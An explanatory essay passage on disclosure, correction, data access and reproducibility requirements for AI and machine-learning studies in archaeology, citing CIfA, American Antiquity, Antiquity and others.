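The Chartered Institute for Archaeologists (CIfA), a professional body based in Britain, advises archaeologists to name the AI tools they used and indicate whether anyone has checked the output for accuracy (*Statement on the use of Artificial Intelligence to support archaeological work*, 2025). This advice covers excavation reports and other work that never goes through a journal. But a note such as "validated by a specialist" is of limited use unless it includes how many outputs the specialist checked and how many were wrong.

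CIfA also endorses the Planning Inspectorate's guidance, *Use of artificial intelligence in casework evidence*. The Inspectorate, which deals with planning appeals in England and Wales, allows people to use AI in their submissions if they follow its advice on disclosure. The advice that CIfA reproduces includes labelling the content for which AI was used, giving the date of use and accepting responsibility for factual accuracy.

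### Corrections after publication

Some of these organisations have general procedures that a critic could use. Antiquity may correct articles after publication, according to its *Funding open access* page. Its *Ethics statement* (2026) also welcomes submissions that debate the ethical standards of earlier articles. Under that statement, the editors can withdraw a paper over ethical problems during review and production, even after accepting it, but not once it is in print.

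CIfA's *Code of conduct* (2025), unlike its statement on AI, is binding on members, and professional conduct panels can consider breaches. A panel might find that an organisation had failed to supervise its staff properly, but that finding would not establish whether a model had identified a site correctly.

None of these procedures is specific to machine learning. Suppose a journal corrects an article because data leakage had raised its model's reported accuracy from 75 to 92 per cent. Museums may already have copied the model's dates into their catalogues, where they look like any other dates. Curators could find and review the affected entries only if each entry recorded the model and version that produced its date.

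### Reasons for keeping material closed

Marwick, an advocate of openness, says in *How reproducibility is gaining first class status in scientific research* that data should be freely available online when this is legally and ethically possible.

Exact site locations can help looters. Hiding the coordinates may not be enough, because anyone with suitable images could use a published detector to find the sites again. Publishing only approximate locations protects the sites better but prevents critics from checking whether a suggested mound is there. At American Antiquity, authors who cannot publish sensitive data can still ask for a reproducibility review. The editor can rerun the analysis in confidence, but other readers have to rely on the editor's conclusion.

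Museums and photographers may own the rights to training images. A team that cannot publish the photographs could still release their inventory numbers with the labels and the split, so that a critic with permission to use the photographs could rebuild the dataset. In The Archaeologist (2026), CIfA's magazine, Martin Newman of Historic England argues that heritage organisations can comply with copyright and data-protection law and still make information accessible. The Archaeologist describes how staff judged the copyright risk of releasing an older national database to be low because it had been online for years without complaints. This reasoning may not apply to a museum that charges for its photographs.

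Communities may also have claims over data about their ancestors. Bellat and colleagues refer to the CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics). The journal Antiquity endorses an international code on archaeologists' obligations to Indigenous peoples, but its editors decide how to apply it in each case. A community might allow one team to reanalyse scans of human remains but refuse to have the scans put online. If it wanted to challenge the original study, it would need access to the data and to an independent specialist.

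Studies that use a company's language model face another difficulty. If the company changes or withdraws the model, nobody outside can run the original again. Kansa (2026), in *Archaeology in the AI Era*, adds that chatbots choose words partly at random and that prices may rise when investors stop subsidising them. Suppose a model sorts 1,000 burial records into cremations and other burials and is right 90 per cent of the time, with its errors falling on different records in each run. The expected agreement between two runs is:

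0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82

About 180 answers would differ if the model were rerun, even if the model itself had not changed. The authors should therefore keep every original answer, so a critic can compare it with the burial record without rerunning the model.

Open data also cost money to maintain. Kansa, technology director of the archaeological data publisher Open Context, recently spent about a week defending its website against automated programs that collect text for AI companies. He cites a 2025 report that such programs had disrupted or slowed 70 per cent of academic repositories.

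Few people have both the time and the skills to reanalyse a study. American Antiquity limits its editor's checks to two working days per article and may leave demanding calculations unchecked. *Introducing the Associate Editor of Reproducibility* describes a similar scheme, in which the editor also need not rerun very large analyses in full. Eleftheriadou and colleagues found that a few institutions produce much of the research on wear and bone marks, so the people best able to check a study may be its authors' colleagues or rivals.

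### Would strict requirements exclude small projects?

An archaeologist with 200 photographs and no programmer may be able to train a useful model with ready-made software. Preparing clean, documented code could take her longer than the analysis. American Antiquity will not review code written for proprietary software such as SPSS or Matlab, so she might also have to learn a new program. Strict code-sharing requirements could therefore favour large, well-funded laboratories. First authors in Europe and the English-speaking countries already dominate the articles in Bellat and colleagues' review.

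Journals could reduce this problem by asking for different amounts of material from different projects. In *Three levels of reproducible workflow remove barriers for archaeologists and increase accessibility*, Marwick (2022) recommends a paper that takes a graded approach. The requirements could also depend on the claim, because a model that helps a museum sort its storeroom needs less scrutiny than one that redates a manuscript or identifies the earliest butchery.

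Some of the most useful material takes little work to provide. The archaeologist with 200 photographs could make a spreadsheet with one row for each photograph, listing the object's number, the label, who assigned it, whether the photograph was used for training or testing, and the model's answer if it was used for testing. A critic could then look for objects that appear in both sets and count the mistakes for each type without running any code.
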